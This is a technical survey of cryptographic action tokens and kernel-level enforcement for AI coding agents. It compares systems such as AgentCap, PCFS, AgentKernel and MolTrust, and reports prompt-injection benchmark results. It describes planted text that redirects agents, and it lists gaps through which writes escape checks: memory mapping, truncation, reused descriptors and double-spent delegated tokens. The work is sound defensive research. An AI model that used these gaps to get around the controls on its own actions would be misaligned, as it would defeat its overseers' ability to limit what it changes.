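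In one of Fatmi's examples, three proposals describe the same action: an agent's plain-English request to deploy the payments service to production, a `deploy` call with the environment `prod`, and a `release` call with the environment `production`. All three have the same canonical form and therefore the same hash. A tool accepts an action only with a signed record for that hash, and the record also includes an expiry and a policy version. In Fatmi's tests, the tools rejected all 10,000 attempts to reuse a record for a different action. But by the paper's measure of coverage, 0.07% of execution attempts in normal operation ran without a valid record. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately.

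Fatmi also traces three versions of a call that sends an email. One has its fields in a different order, and another has an empty metadata field and a space after the message text "ok". Faramesh gives all three the same hash. Removing the space is harmless in an email, but in a file it changes the bytes and, in some formats, the meaning. A canonical form for file writes should therefore standardise the description of the action but not the file's content. The worked token does this by hashing the file's exact bytes.

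RFC 8785, a specification for canonical JSON, fixes the order of field names and the format of numbers. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, uses it for the documents that list an agent's public keys. But RFC 8785 leaves text values unchanged, so `./settings.toml` and `/home/ana/project/settings.toml` remain different even when they refer to the same file. Xu and colleagues note that, in general, a consistent encoding doesn't by itself give equivalent actions the same identity. CapLease relies on separate rules for each tool to do that, and it rejects a call whose meaning is ambiguous. At a system call, the kernel can resolve the ambiguity between file paths because it has to find the file anyway.

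The conversion in Faramesh took a median of 0.42 ms on an Apple M1 computer, and the whole decision took 2.24 ms. In a determinism test, 10,000 runs all produced the same hash. This shows that the code is consistent, but not that it gives different actions different hashes, which matters more for security.

### Authentication tags and digital signatures

An *authentication tag* is a short value that the issuer computes from the token and a secret key. The enforcement point repeats the computation with the same key and compares the results. For a *digital signature*, the issuer signs the token with a private key that it never shares, and the enforcement point checks the signature with the matching public key.

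Shared-key designs and signatures both detect any change to the token. Prakash objects to shared-key designs because any program that can verify a token can also forge one. A signature lets a program verify tokens without being able to create them.

Prakash timed the verification of signed 356-byte tokens on an Apple M3 Max. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) reports verification times for an agent authorisation system that also uses Ed25519. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) give the closest measurement for tags in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*. They protect a session token with AES-GCM, a form of encryption that includes a tag.

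| | Authentication tag | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue a token | Anyone with the secret key | Only the holder of the private key |
| Who can verify it | Anyone with the same secret key | Anyone with the public key |
| Size | 32 bytes (HMAC-SHA-256), 16 bytes (AES-GCM) | 64 bytes (Ed25519) |
| Measured time | 0.02 ms to reject an altered token (Sambrook and Sovio) | 0.049 ms in Rust and 0.189 ms in Python (Prakash); 0.080 ms (Suresh and Gao) |

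These times come from different machines and programs, so they show only the rough scale. Prakash's two results differ by almost a factor of four because of the programming language alone.

In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 ms of an average total of 2.75 seconds. But in a build that triggers 100,000 checked calls, verifying a signature on each call at the speed Prakash measured in Rust would add about 4.9 seconds to the 3.5 seconds Sandlock's supervisor would take.

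A tag works well for checks inside the kernel when the issuer runs on the same machine. An attacker who controls the kernel can already let any call through, so stealing the key from kernel memory would give them little more power over that machine. Each machine needs its own key, because an attacker who took over one machine could use a shared key to forge tokens for all the others.

A signature is safer than a tag when one issuer serves many machines. It also suits a supervisor outside the kernel, which continually reads untrusted data from the agent. If a bug exposes the supervisor's memory, the attacker finds only a public key, which can't sign tokens. An auditor can also verify later that a signed token came from the holder of the private key, whereas the enforcement point could have produced a token that carries a tag.

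If a trusted process verifies the signature and records the approval in an eBPF map, the kernel needs no public-key cryptography.

### Delegation by narrowing

An agent may start a helper agent and want it to make the approved change. The helper cannot use the original token because that token names the parent agent. The parent could ask the issuer for another token, but some designs let the parent create one itself, as long as the new token grants no more than the old one.

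Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token, and a separate gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. They define the token as a list of thirteen items:

⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

An action token contains its identifier *j*, the agent *u*, the action *a*, the resource *r*, the agent's declared intent *i*, the session *s*, a trust score *θ*, the issue time *q*, the expiry time *e* and the number of permitted calls *b*. *P* lists the permissions that the agent must already hold. *G* lists groups of permissions that the agent may not hold together, and *ρ* refers to an entry in the audit log.

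The trust score falls when the policy engine denies a request or when an executed call looks abnormal. With the default settings, three abnormal events in a row reduce it from 0.8 to 0.27. AgentCap then revokes all the agent's tokens and issues no more.

The list covers most of the fields in the worked example but has no policy version, arguments or content hash. AgentCap checks sensitive arguments before it issues the token. In its banking policy, for instance, it looks for evidence that the recipient of a payment came from the user and not from a document the agent read, but the recipient is not among the thirteen items. A token of this form for `settings.toml` would permit a write with any content, so a system-call gate would have to add the hash.

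A delegated token also records who passed it on, who received it, its parent token and the remaining delegation depth *d*, the number of times that agents may pass it on again. The new token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

When a parent passes a token to a helper, the action and resource must stay the same. The number of calls and the lifetime can shrink or stay the same, and the depth must fall at each step, which limits the chain's length. If the parent holds a token for three writes that expires in 30 seconds, it can give the helper one write within 10 seconds, but not a fourth write or access to a second file.

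The delegating agent signs the new token. The gateway starts with the last token in the chain and works back to the original, checking each signature, each limit and whether anyone has revoked a link. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 ms.

These inequalities don't prevent double spending. A parent and a helper could each hold a token for one write, which satisfies b′ ≤ b but allows two writes in total. CapLease keeps the total within the original limit by making each delegated authorisation use up or reserve part of its parent's budget.

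AIP allows more flexible narrowing, since an agent can pass on some of its tools and withhold the others. Prakash ran 100 attempts to add a tool, raise a budget or extend an expiry, and the software rejected all of them. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. With five delegations, verification took 0.745 ms in Rust and 0.447 ms in Python, whose library evaluates the rules less thoroughly.

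Deciding whether one file grant is narrower than another takes some care. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose chains in which each grant may only restrict the previous one, and note that the test for this depends on the domain. One of their examples is a file system that confines an agent to a directory and its subdirectories. Comparing only the start of the path would wrongly accept `/home/ana/project-old` as part of `/home/ana/project`, because the first path begins with the second. AgentCap avoids such errors by requiring the delegated resource to be identical to the parent's, so a parent with access to a directory cannot delegate access to just one file in it.

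### How well AgentCap performed

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases), two sets of tasks containing planted text meant to redirect an agent. They ran each case with and without AgentCap and counted how often the attacker's action happened and how often the agent still completed the user's task.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
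|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

AgentCap greatly reduced attacks, but it also lowered task completion. Under attack, completion fell by 8 to 12 percentage points on InjecAgent. With no attack, it fell by 3 to 12 points across the four settings. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

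The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, and on AgentDojo they finalised them before the test runs. They did not write rules against particular attacks, but they knew in advance which tasks the agents would perform. An organisation with a general-purpose coding agent knows much less about its agent's future tasks. AgentCap did better on both security and task completion than Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy while it works, but part of that advantage may come from the handwritten policies.

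Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to make the agent write a misleading answer, which no check on tools can stop. The others used an argument that the policy left unprotected or planted text in a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

The benchmark results are mainly evidence for AgentCap's policy, because the attacks tried to influence the model rather than forge a token. A gateway that made the same decisions and kept them in its own memory should have blocked the same calls. Separate scripted tests covered the tokens more directly. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session, but nine is a small sample.

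### Committing to content before the agent reads anything

The content hash in the example token ensures that the file receives the bytes the issuer approved. Those bytes may still differ from what the user wanted, because text planted in the repository could have influenced the agent before it wrote them.

Sambrook and Sovio address this by fixing the content earlier. In their system, agents request digital signatures for documents and Git commits, while the private key stays in a hardware device that never releases it. The agent cannot steal the key, but planted text could still persuade it to have the wrong document signed. The system prevents this in three steps:

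1. Before the agent reads any outside material, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the intended document and registers it through a command that the agent cannot use.
2. The agent does its work and asks for a signature.
3. A Python server in front of the device hashes the document that the agent submitted. If the result differs from the registered hash, the server refuses in under a millisecond, without consulting a language model.

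Sambrook and Sovio ran attacks from an AgentDojo template against three models. Without their protections, 18.1% of 144 attempts succeeded, compared with none when the protections were on. In 36 of these attempts, the attacker wanted the agent to reveal a private key, but the protected system had no key file to read. The hash check applied to the other 108. As they point out, its success follows directly from comparing hashes, because a substitute document has a different hash. The experiment therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but the security depends on the hash function and on when the commitment is made.

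The operator can commit to a hash of the content only if they know the content in advance. Sambrook and Sovio give the example of a developer who asks an agent to apply a patch the developer has already reviewed. The developer can commit to that patch's hash. If the developer instead asks the agent to find and fix a bug, there is no patch to hash until the agent writes one. In that case the system asks a person to approve the signature. It also has a language model compare the request with the user's instructions, but the model's output depended heavily on the file name, and Sambrook and Sovio do not rely on it for security.

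Most of what a coding agent writes is like the bug fix. The change to `settings.toml` is an exception if the user has specified the new value. The issuer can then make the change on its own copy, hash the result and sign the token before the agent opens the repository. For new source code, the issuer can only hash what the agent has already written, so it has to evaluate the content itself or refer it to someone who can. A fixed directory rule works better for test caches and compiled files, which no one is likely to review.

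## Checking the token before the call goes ahead

A valid token shows that the issuer approved an action, but not that the machine carried out that action and no other. If an agent presents a genuine token for `settings.toml`, the kernel could still open a different file if the software that checks the token and the software that opens the file use different descriptions of the call. A signature cannot prevent this, so the protection has to come from how the enforcement point ties the check to the call it is holding.

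### Approved requests and executed requests

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) formalises this gap and distinguishes two properties. *Authorisation-request binding* stops proof of approval for one request from being used for another. *Runtime execution binding* means that the machine executes the request that the proof covers.

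Their scheme uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. They write an agent's request as

q = (id, α, res, c, pid, n, t)

where id identifies the agent, α is the action, res is the resource, c is the context (such as the session or the level of risk), pid is the policy version, n is a nonce and t is the time. The agent sends a gateway its identity, the policy version, the nonce, the time, and hashes of the action and context. It adds a proof that its private data match its public identity and both hashes, and that the policy permits the request.

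The gateway can then confirm, for example, that an agent has sufficient clearance without learning its exact clearance level. It accepts the request if the proof is valid and the nonce and time are fresh. But acceptance has a limit, which the paper expresses as

VerifyAuth(pp, x, π) = 1 ⇏ q_exec = q_auth

Here pp stands for the proof system's public parameters, x for what the gateway can read, and π for the proof. The formula means that a valid proof does not imply that the executed request equals the authorised one. The agent computes the proof before acting, from a description of what it intends to do and without access to the machine's later state. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that closing the gap requires a trusted component that operates at execution time. They suggest secure hardware, signed reports of what software a machine is running, or verifiable receipts for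 completed actions, but leave the problem open.

The paper acknowledges that the gap is related to the check-to-use race, and contributes a formal model of authorisation that includes it. The model's security properties are still candidate definitions supported by informal arguments, and the prototype implements only part of the model. It ties a proof to an agent, a hashed plan, a nonce and a time, but leaves out the context and policy version. Its gateway returns "permit" or "deny" and does not intercept system calls, so it supplies only the authorisation half of a token-based gate.

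An ordinary signed token has the same limitation, but a check at the system call can overcome it because the operating system executes the request. If the enforcement point builds its description of the request from the held call, and the kernel then uses exactly the values the enforcement point checked, the executed request matches the approved one in every field the token covers.

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a protected component validates a proposed action and releases an authority for that action alone. The last component able to prevent the effect, which Das calls the *finality sink*, verifies the authority again immediately before the action happens. This catches approvals that have gone stale, for instance because an administrator has since changed the policy. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet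 Engineering Task Force, and it has no status as a standard.

Das also requires a finality sink to make the action technically impossible to complete unless verification succeeds. A firewall or policy engine does not qualify just because it performs checks. A failed check must stop the action rather than only raise an alert, and timeouts and network failures must also lead to refusal.

The draft places these sinks at tool dispatchers, shell interfaces, payment systems and similar boundaries. When a coding agent runs tests, a sink at the shell interface would check the command that starts them but not the system calls they make. Das's conditions are more useful to this scheme when a designer applies them to the system call itself.

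### Three ways to connect the check to the call

Suppose `sed` is about to open `settings.toml` for writing, and the agent holds a token for that action.

In an *in-call check*, the program passes the token to the kernel as an extra argument to the system call, and the kernel verifies it before carrying out the call. Standard Linux system calls have no parameter for a token, so this design needs changes to both the kernel and the programs.

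In a *supervised call*, a trusted process outside the agent checks the token and performs the action itself, as a seccomp supervisor does when it opens a file for the caller. Programs don't have to pass the token to the kernel, so they need no changes.

With a *pre-installed rule*, a trusted service checks the token before the call arrives and gives the kernel a short-lived rule. For example, an entry in an eBPF map could allow the agent's processes to open one inode for writing during the next few seconds.

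Researchers built in-call checks and supervised calls long before AI agents existed, and their measurements are still the most detailed evidence of the overhead such checks add.

### Authenticated System Calls

The in-call check dates from at least 2005, when Rajagopalan, Hiltunen and colleagues, in *Authenticated System Calls*, added one to Linux. They wanted to limit the damage when an attacker takes control of a program through a flaw in its code. Their system prepares each program before anyone runs it:

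1. A trusted installer reads the executable file and finds every place that makes a system call, known as a *call site*.
2. It analyses the code, without running it, to find arguments that always have the same value.
3. For each call site, it computes a 128-bit authentication tag with a secret key that the program never receives.
4. It rewrites the program so that each call passes two extra arguments: a descriptor that lists the fixed parts of the call, and a pointer to the tag.

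One example in the paper is a call to `fcntl`, which performs various operations on an open file. The analysis finds that the second argument is always 2 but cannot determine the first, which identifies the file. The tag covers these values, in hexadecimal:

| Part of the call | Value |
|---|---|
| System call number | `005c` |
| Descriptor: call site and second argument are fixed | `00000011` |
| Address of the call site | `0806c57b` |
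| Second argument | `00000002` |

When the program runs, the kernel builds the same sequence of values from the actual call, using the return address to work out the call site. It then recomputes the tag and compares it with the one the program supplied. If they match, the call proceeds. Otherwise, the kernel terminates the process, logs the call and alerts the administrator. It also blocks any call without a tag.

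The program keeps the descriptor and the tag in its own memory and could alter either, but without the key it cannot compute a tag that matches an altered descriptor.

Each program carries its own policy, so the kernel needs no policy table and its part stays small. Rajagopalan and colleagues added just over 200 lines to the kernel's call handler, plus a cryptographic library of about 3,000 lines. They then attacked a test program they had written with deliberate flaws. The attacks opened a shell with full administrator rights on an unprotected system but failed against the protected version.

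They also measured the cost of individual calls in processor cycles:

| Call | Without the check | With the check | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| `getpid` (returns the process's ID) | 1,141 | 5,045 | 342.2% |
| `gettimeofday` | 1,395 | 5,703 | 308.8% |
| `read`, 4,096 bytes | 7,324 | 10,013 | 36.7% |
| `write`, 4,096 bytes | 39,479 | 40,396 | 2.3% |

Rajagopalan and colleagues report that the check adds about 4,000 cycles per call, or 1.3 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor. That more than quadruples the time for a trivial call such as `getpid` but matters much less for a write. The 2.3% overhead given for `write` is probably too low, because it amounts to only 917 extra cycles and the check should take about as long as it does for `getpid`. Even 4,000 extra cycles would lengthen the write by only about 10%.

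With tag checks, ten complete programs ran 0.06% to 3.24% slower, or 1.78% on average. The largest slowdown was in a circuit-layout program that spends most of its time on computation and whose run times varied by several seconds, so tag checks may not explain all of it. In a separate test, the total time for a series of file operations that made about 12,000 system calls per iteration rose from 258.7 to 261.5 seconds, or 1.09%.

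The main weakness is that the tag covers so little of each call. The analysis could fix only 30–40% of the arguments, and the kernel accepts any value for the rest. The file descriptor in the `fcntl` example is one of these unchecked arguments. A text editor's file path would be another, because the user supplies it at run time. The tag would therefore confirm that `sed` may open files from that place in its code, but not that it may open `settings.toml`.

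The tag also covers the address of a fixed piece of text, not the text itself, so the scheme depends on the operating system to keep that memory unchanged. Because a tag does not identify the program it belongs to, the kernel would also accept it from another program.

Rajagopalan and colleagues proposed several remedies but had not implemented them:

- An administrator could supply a missing argument or a pattern for it, such as `/home/smith/www/*`. The tag would protect the pattern, and the kernel would compare the actual argument with it.
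- The kernel could require that a `read` use a file descriptor returned by a particular earlier `open`. By the paper's own counts for four programs, covering descriptors as well would raise the protected share to between 55% and 64% of the arguments that carry information into the kernel.
- The tag could cover the contents of fixed text as well as its address. The kernel would then have to handle very long text and invalid addresses safely, since the program chooses what to pass.
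- Each call could be valid only after certain earlier calls in the same program. With labels unique to each program, this would stop a process from combining tags from several programs. The record of the last call would stay in the program's memory, protected by another tag and a counter in the kernel.
- The kernel could resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it compares a path with the policy.

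The timing of approval is also a problem for agents. The installer approves a call site once, and that call site's tag remains valid every time the program runs. The tag has no expiry or nonce and isn't tied to a session. When `sed` opens a file, the tag is the same whether the user asked for the edit or text planted in the repository prompted it.

Agents also write new programs. The kernel would block a newly compiled test until the trusted installer had processed it, which is safe but slow. It would not block a new Python script in this way, because the script's calls come from the Python interpreter, which already has its tags.

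An agent scheme could keep the kernel's recomputation and replace the installer's permanent tags with tokens that each cover one action. The kernel would have to copy each path into its own memory once, then use that copy for both the check and the operation.

### The Proof-Carrying File System

*A Proof-Carrying File System* (Garg and Pfenning, 2009) describes PCFS, a supervised design for organisations with complicated rules about who may read which files. Its main case study formalised the rules for sharing classified information among US intelligence agencies. Checking such rules is slow, so PCFS does it before the file operation and records the result in a cryptographic capability that the file system can check quickly.

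In their example, Bob wants to read Alice's file `/secret.txt`. The policy requires that he is an employee, that his clearance is above the file's classification and that Alice has given permission. Administrators and users state these rules and facts in signed certificates. The process then runs as follows:

1. Bob's software searches for a formal proof that the certificates allow him to read the file. This typically takes several hundred milliseconds. Nobody has to trust the search program, because a faulty proof will fail the next step.
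2. A trusted verifier checks the certificates' signatures and the logic of the proof. This takes from tens to a few hundred milliseconds.
3. The verifier gives Bob a *procap*, short for "proven capability". It names the user, the file and the permission, lists any conditions that still need checking, and carries an authentication tag. Only the verifier and the file system have the key.
4. Bob puts the procap in a store that the file system can read.
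5. When Bob's program opens the file, the kernel forwards the request to the PCFS server through Fuse, a Linux module that lets an ordinary process act as a file system. The server finds the procap and checks it, then performs the operation on the underlying disk and returns the result. If the procap is missing or invalid, the program gets an error.

The conditions in the procap deal with changes between approval and use, as the hash of the old file does in an action token. Bob's procap is valid only if Alice still owns the file, its label is still "secret" and the date is between the start of 2008 and the end of 2009. The server checks all three at the time of access. Garg and Pfenning prove that if these checks succeed, the original proof holds for the file system at that moment.

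Existing programs run on PCFS without modification because they never handle procaps. The server uses the user, the file and the requested permission to locate the right procap. In the running example, `sed` and the test runner could stay as they are. But PCFS identifies a caller by its Linux user ID, so an agent would need its own ID. If it ran under the developer's ID, it could use all the developer's procaps.

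Garg and Pfenning compared PCFS with a version of the same arrangement that performed no access checks:

| Operation | PCFS | Without access checks |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a file's details, procap already in memory | 42.2 µs | 27.7 µs |
| Look up a file's details, procap not in memory | 173.2 µs | 27.7 µs |
| Read a 1 GB file | 539 MB/s | 567 MB/s |
| Write a 1 GB file | 73 MB/s | 76 MB/s |
| Create files | 1,386 per second | 4,738 per second |
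| Delete files | 1,989 per second | 15,429 per second |
| Unpack, compile and delete the OpenSSL source code | 126 s | 114 s |

Cryptography accounts for very little of the checking time. Verifying the tag takes 1 to 2 microseconds, while loading a procap that is not in memory adds about 130 microseconds, mostly for reading and parsing it. Keeping current tokens in memory would therefore speed up a token scheme more than a faster tag algorithm would.

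File creation is slow because PCFS writes six default procaps for every new file. These let a program use its own temporary files for a fixed period without an administrator's help. PCFS removes the procaps when the program deletes the file, which slows deletion too. Software builds create many files, and the OpenSSL test took about 10% longer with the checks.

The same test took 94 seconds on an ordinary Linux file system. Sending file operations through an outside process therefore added 20 seconds, and the access checks added another 12. For a coding agent that runs builds all day, sending calls through the supervisor may add more delay than checking the tokens.

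The measurements also support separating the decision from the check. The largest proofs in the case study had about 1,100 steps and relied on 70 certificates. Verifying one took nearly 100 milliseconds, so a file system that verified such a proof at every access could handle only about ten operations a second. An issuer that consults a language model or a person would be even slower.

PCFS normally checks access only when a program opens a file, although an administrator can also turn on checks for each later read or write. A procap is also much broader than the token for `settings.toml`. It permits any content, any number of times, for as long as its conditions hold. Because the data passes through the server, a developer could extend PCFS to compare the content with a hash.

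### Trusted code, speed and races

The table compares the three designs using these measurements and, for the supervised call, the test of Sandlock's supervisor described earlier.

| | In-call check | Supervised call | Pre-installed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where software verifies the token | In the kernel | In an outside process, during the call | In an outside process, before the call |
| Additional trusted code | About 3,200 lines in the kernel for Authenticated System Calls, plus the installer | About 10,000 lines outside the kernel for the PCFS server, plus the proof verifier | A service outside the kernel and a short program at each hook |
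| Added time per call | About 4,000 cycles | About 15 µs in PCFS on top of the Fuse detour; 35 µs in Sandlock, without a token | One lookup in the kernel |
| Exposure to races | Low if the kernel checks and uses one copy of the arguments | Low if the supervisor checks and uses one copy | Low for the file's identity, but conditions may change while the rule is active |

Line counts are only a rough guide to risk. A fault in kernel code can crash the machine or expose all its memory. The PCFS server runs outside the kernel but has administrator rights over the underlying disk, so a fault in it could expose every file it protects. With a pre-installed rule, the service that parses tokens can run outside the kernel with few privileges beyond the right to update rules. The eBPF verifier limits what the program at the hook can do.

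The speed of an in-call check depends on the type of token. Authenticated System Calls used a shared-key tag. A public-key signature would take much longer to verify, at least 49 microseconds in the results reported earlier. A pre-installed rule avoids repeating that work when one token covers several calls, such as a test run's writes to cache files in one directory. If a token permits only one write, the service still has to verify a signature for each write, and the only gain is that it does so before the program starts waiting.

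A pre-installed rule also handles redirected paths well, because it can refer to an inode instead of a name. But if the rule lasts 60 seconds and applies to all the agent's processes, any of them can use it during that time, perhaps repeatedly, unless the hook removes the rule after the first use.

Pre-installed rules cannot cover an action that nobody foresaw, such as a test writing outside the project, but a supervisor can hold the call and ask the issuer. A supervisor can also examine content that a program produces only after opening a file, so it is the better choice for the write to `settings.toml`. Pre-installed rules are better for frequent, predictable operations whose content the issuer does not need to inspect.

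### What current agent systems enforce

Three recent systems for AI agents come close to this scheme: AgentKernel, an architecture proposed by Zou and colleagues; Nono, an open-source sandbox covered in Help Net Security's *Nono*; and the identity company MolTrust's own product, described in its *We Enforced AI Agent Authorization at the Linux Kernel Level* (2026). All three use signatures and some form of kernel technology, but none of these sources describes a kernel that verifies a signature before allowing a call.

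| System | Does it stop a forbidden system call? | What the signature covers | Where software checks the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKernel | Its designers claim so but have published no test | The agent's identity and maximum permissions | In AgentKernel's own service, outside the Linux kernel |
| Nono | Yes, through Landlock or its macOS counterpart | Bundles of agent instructions | Outside the system call path |
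| MolTrust | No, its kernel monitor reports the attempt | A list of what the agent may and may not do | At MolTrust's API |

AgentKernel uses pre-installed rules. Before each tool runs, a privileged background process works out which file paths, network endpoints and domain lookups the tool may use. It loads this allow-list into eBPF programs and then starts the tool, and every child process inherits the same limits. The permissions come from the overlap between what the developer, the operator and the current context allow:

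S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

If the developer allows network access but the operator does not, the tool gets none. No party can widen what another has restricted.

The signatures in AgentKernel are on *identity cards*, which state who built the agent, what code it runs, who operates it, where it runs and the most it may ever do. The Agent Kernel, a service separate from the Linux kernel, checks the cards and holds the agent's private key. The eBPF programs then compare calls with the allow-list but don't verify signatures. The list applies to a whole tool run, so if it lets `sed` write in the project directory, `sed` can change any file there until it exits.

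It is less clear whether AgentKernel blocks a forbidden call before it takes effect. Zou and colleagues state that no process can make a call outside its list, but they also say that the background process pauses any process that breaks the rules and then applies a remedy. They mention "eBPF probes or system hooks" without specifying which. If the programs run at ordinary tracepoints, they can only observe the call, and a later pause may come too late to prevent the write. Zou and colleagues have not yet published performance measurements, including how long it takes to install and remove the rules for each tool.

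Nono does block calls. According to Help Net Security, it uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt, Apple's equivalent, on macOS. A newer feature gives each tool call its own file and network access, which expires when the call finishes. Since a process cannot remove its own Landlock rules, a natural way to do this is to run each tool in a separate process, so that its permissions end when the process exits. Access then lasts as long as the call does, whereas a token with a 60-second expiry may outlast a one-second edit or run out during a long build.

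Nono also keeps real passwords and access keys away from tools. A tool receives a stand-in, and a trusted proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real credential when the tool contacts an approved service. As in a supervised call, a trusted process performs the sensitive step. Help Net Security's description of Nono doesn't mention a signed token for each call. Zou and colleagues note that Nono can sign bundles of agent instructions through Sigstore, a system for verifying where software comes from. The signature shows who supplied the instructions, but not whether anyone approved a particular write.

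MolTrust claims more in its headline than its test showed. The company issues *Agent Authorization Envelopes*, signed credentials that list permitted and forbidden actions, and its API verifies an agent's envelope when the agent calls it. To cover agents that act without calling the API, MolTrust added three custom rules to Falco, the open-source monitor that Prempti is also based on. In the test, an agent whose envelope prohibited configuration changes tried to create a file under `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings.

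Falco reported the launch of `touch` and the attempted write. Another program forwarded both alerts to MolTrust, which added them to the agent's permanent record. But by MolTrust's own account, the container's ordinary permissions blocked the write. Falco only detected it, and the envelope's signature played no part in blocking it. If the container had allowed writes to `/etc`, nothing in the described setup would have stopped this one, so the setup would not meet Das's requirement that a failed check prevent the action.

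MolTrust argues that a failed attempt is still worth recording because it is evidence of intent. An issuer could use these records to decide whether to grant an agent more tokens, but an agent that mistyped a path would leave the same trace as one following an attacker's instructions. The alert in MolTrust's test also reported that the agent "wrote to restricted path", although the write had failed. Anyone using the records would therefore need to check separately whether an action took effect.

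## Gating file writes

On Linux, a program can change a file through several system calls. It can write to a file it has opened, truncate it, rename another file over it, or map it into memory and edit it there. If a token check covers only some of these operations, an agent can still change files through the others.

### The operations that change a file

The table shows where a Linux security module can refuse each operation, and which Landlock right covers it.

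| Operation | Typical calls | LSM hook | Landlock right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for writing | `openat` | `file_open` | Write |
| Write to an open file | `write`, `pwrite64` | `file_permission` | None, decided at opening |
| Truncate | `truncate`, `ftruncate` | `path_truncate`, `file_truncate` | Truncate |
| Create | `openat` with a creation flag | `path_mknod`, `inode_create` | Create, on the directory |
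| Rename | `rename`, `renameat2` | `path_rename` | Create and remove, on the directories |
| Add a second name (hard link) | `link` | `path_link` | Create, on the directory |
| Delete | `unlink` | `path_unlink` | Remove, on the directory |
| Change permissions or owner | `chmod`, `chown` | `path_chmod`, `path_chown`, `inode_setattr` | None available |
| Map into memory for writing | `mmap` | `mmap_file` | None, decided at opening |

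A rule on opening files also covers writing and memory mapping, because a program must open a file for writing before it can do either. Each of the other operations needs its own rule.

The hook names don't always show what the hooks cover. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Development*, `path_mknod` applies to regular files as well as the special files its name suggests. `inode_setattr` runs whenever the kernel changes a file's attributes, so one program attached to it can check truncation, ownership and permissions. According to an older edition of the kernel documentation, the `path_` hooks depend on a build option, so a designer has to confirm that the target kernel includes them.

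Landlock treats truncation as a separate right from writing, so a policy that blocks only writing can still let a program empty a file that it opens only for reading. Salaün recommends granting both rights or withholding both. Renaming or linking a file into another directory needs a further right, which Landlock denies unless a rule grants it. Even with that right, the file can't gain access rights through the move, so an agent can't make a read-only file writable by moving it to a writable directory.

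Landlock cannot restrict `chmod`, `chown`, or changes to extended attributes or timestamps. To allow such a change on only one file, a designer can attach an eBPF program to an LSM hook.

### What an open file allows

Linux normally decides whether a program may write to a file when the program opens it. The kernel follows the path, checks permissions and returns a file descriptor. Later `write` calls use the descriptor, so the kernel doesn't have to find the file again each time.

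Landlock also fixes the right to truncate a file when a process opens it (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*), so a process can hold two descriptors for the same file, one that permits truncation and one that doesn't.

Kernel developers had to decide when to check permission as they added truncation control to Landlock. Noack (2022) proposed patches that checked every truncation. A reviewer objected that they would also restrict files opened before the sandbox took effect or received from another process, and wanted the check made when a program opens a file or supplies a path. For Linux 6.2, Torvalds merged a change that split the truncation hook into one for paths and one for files already open.

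A 60-second token limits when `sed` may open `settings.toml`, but not how long `sed` may write to it. The file descriptor stays usable until every process with a copy has closed it. Child processes can inherit copies, and a process can send one to an unrelated program. A check at `file_permission` could refuse writes after the token expires. However, that hook doesn't run when a program changes a file through mapped memory, because storing a value in memory involves no system call. To enforce an expiry on writing, the enforcement point would also have to refuse writable shared mappings.

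A token that allows only one exact file content is harder to enforce, because the new content usually doesn't exist when the program opens the file. The `file_permission` hook receives the open file and the type of access but not the data, so it can't check the content. A supervisor could pause each `write` call and copy the data, but programs often write a file in several pieces, sometimes out of order. The token's hash covers the finished file, so no single piece will match it. If the supervisor waits for the last piece before checking the hash, the earlier pieces will have already changed the file by the time it finds a mismatch.

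### Signing every write

One way around this is to sign each piece separately. *CapsuleFS A Multi-credential DataCapsule Filesystem* (Hu, Huang and Yang, 2025) presents a file system that does this. It is "multi-credential" because several users, each with their own key, can write to storage that accepts only one writing key.

A write passes through three components:

1. The client presents CapsuleFS to the user's programs as an ordinary file system. It divides a file into fixed-size blocks and signs each one with the client's private key. The block also records the client's public key and the ID of the user who made the request.
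2. A service called the middleware verifies the signature and checks whether the file's access list includes that user. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the block and signs it with the storage system's writing key, which only the middleware holds.
3. The storage server adds the block to a chain of records linked by hashes. Clients can use the chain to detect a server that returns altered data.

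In simulated attacks, the middleware rejected a write whose data no longer matched its signature, a write signed by someone not on the access list, and writes from a user whose key had been removed from that list. Like the Proof-Carrying File System, CapsuleFS makes a cryptographic check part of the write. But the client signs its own blocks, so a signature shows who wrote the data but doesn't show that anyone else approved it. If an agent held the client's key, it could sign a harmful change to any file it was allowed to edit. An action token avoids this because the agent has no access to the issuer's key.

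The overhead was very high. Hu and colleagues compared CapsuleFS with NFS, a common network file system without these checks:

| Task | CapsuleFS | CapsuleFS without cryptography | NFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one block | 411.64 ms | 9.09 ms | not measured |
| Write a 1 MB file | 157.8 s | 2.4 s | 0.0013 s |
| Compile a small program | 22.93 s | not measured | 0.15 s |
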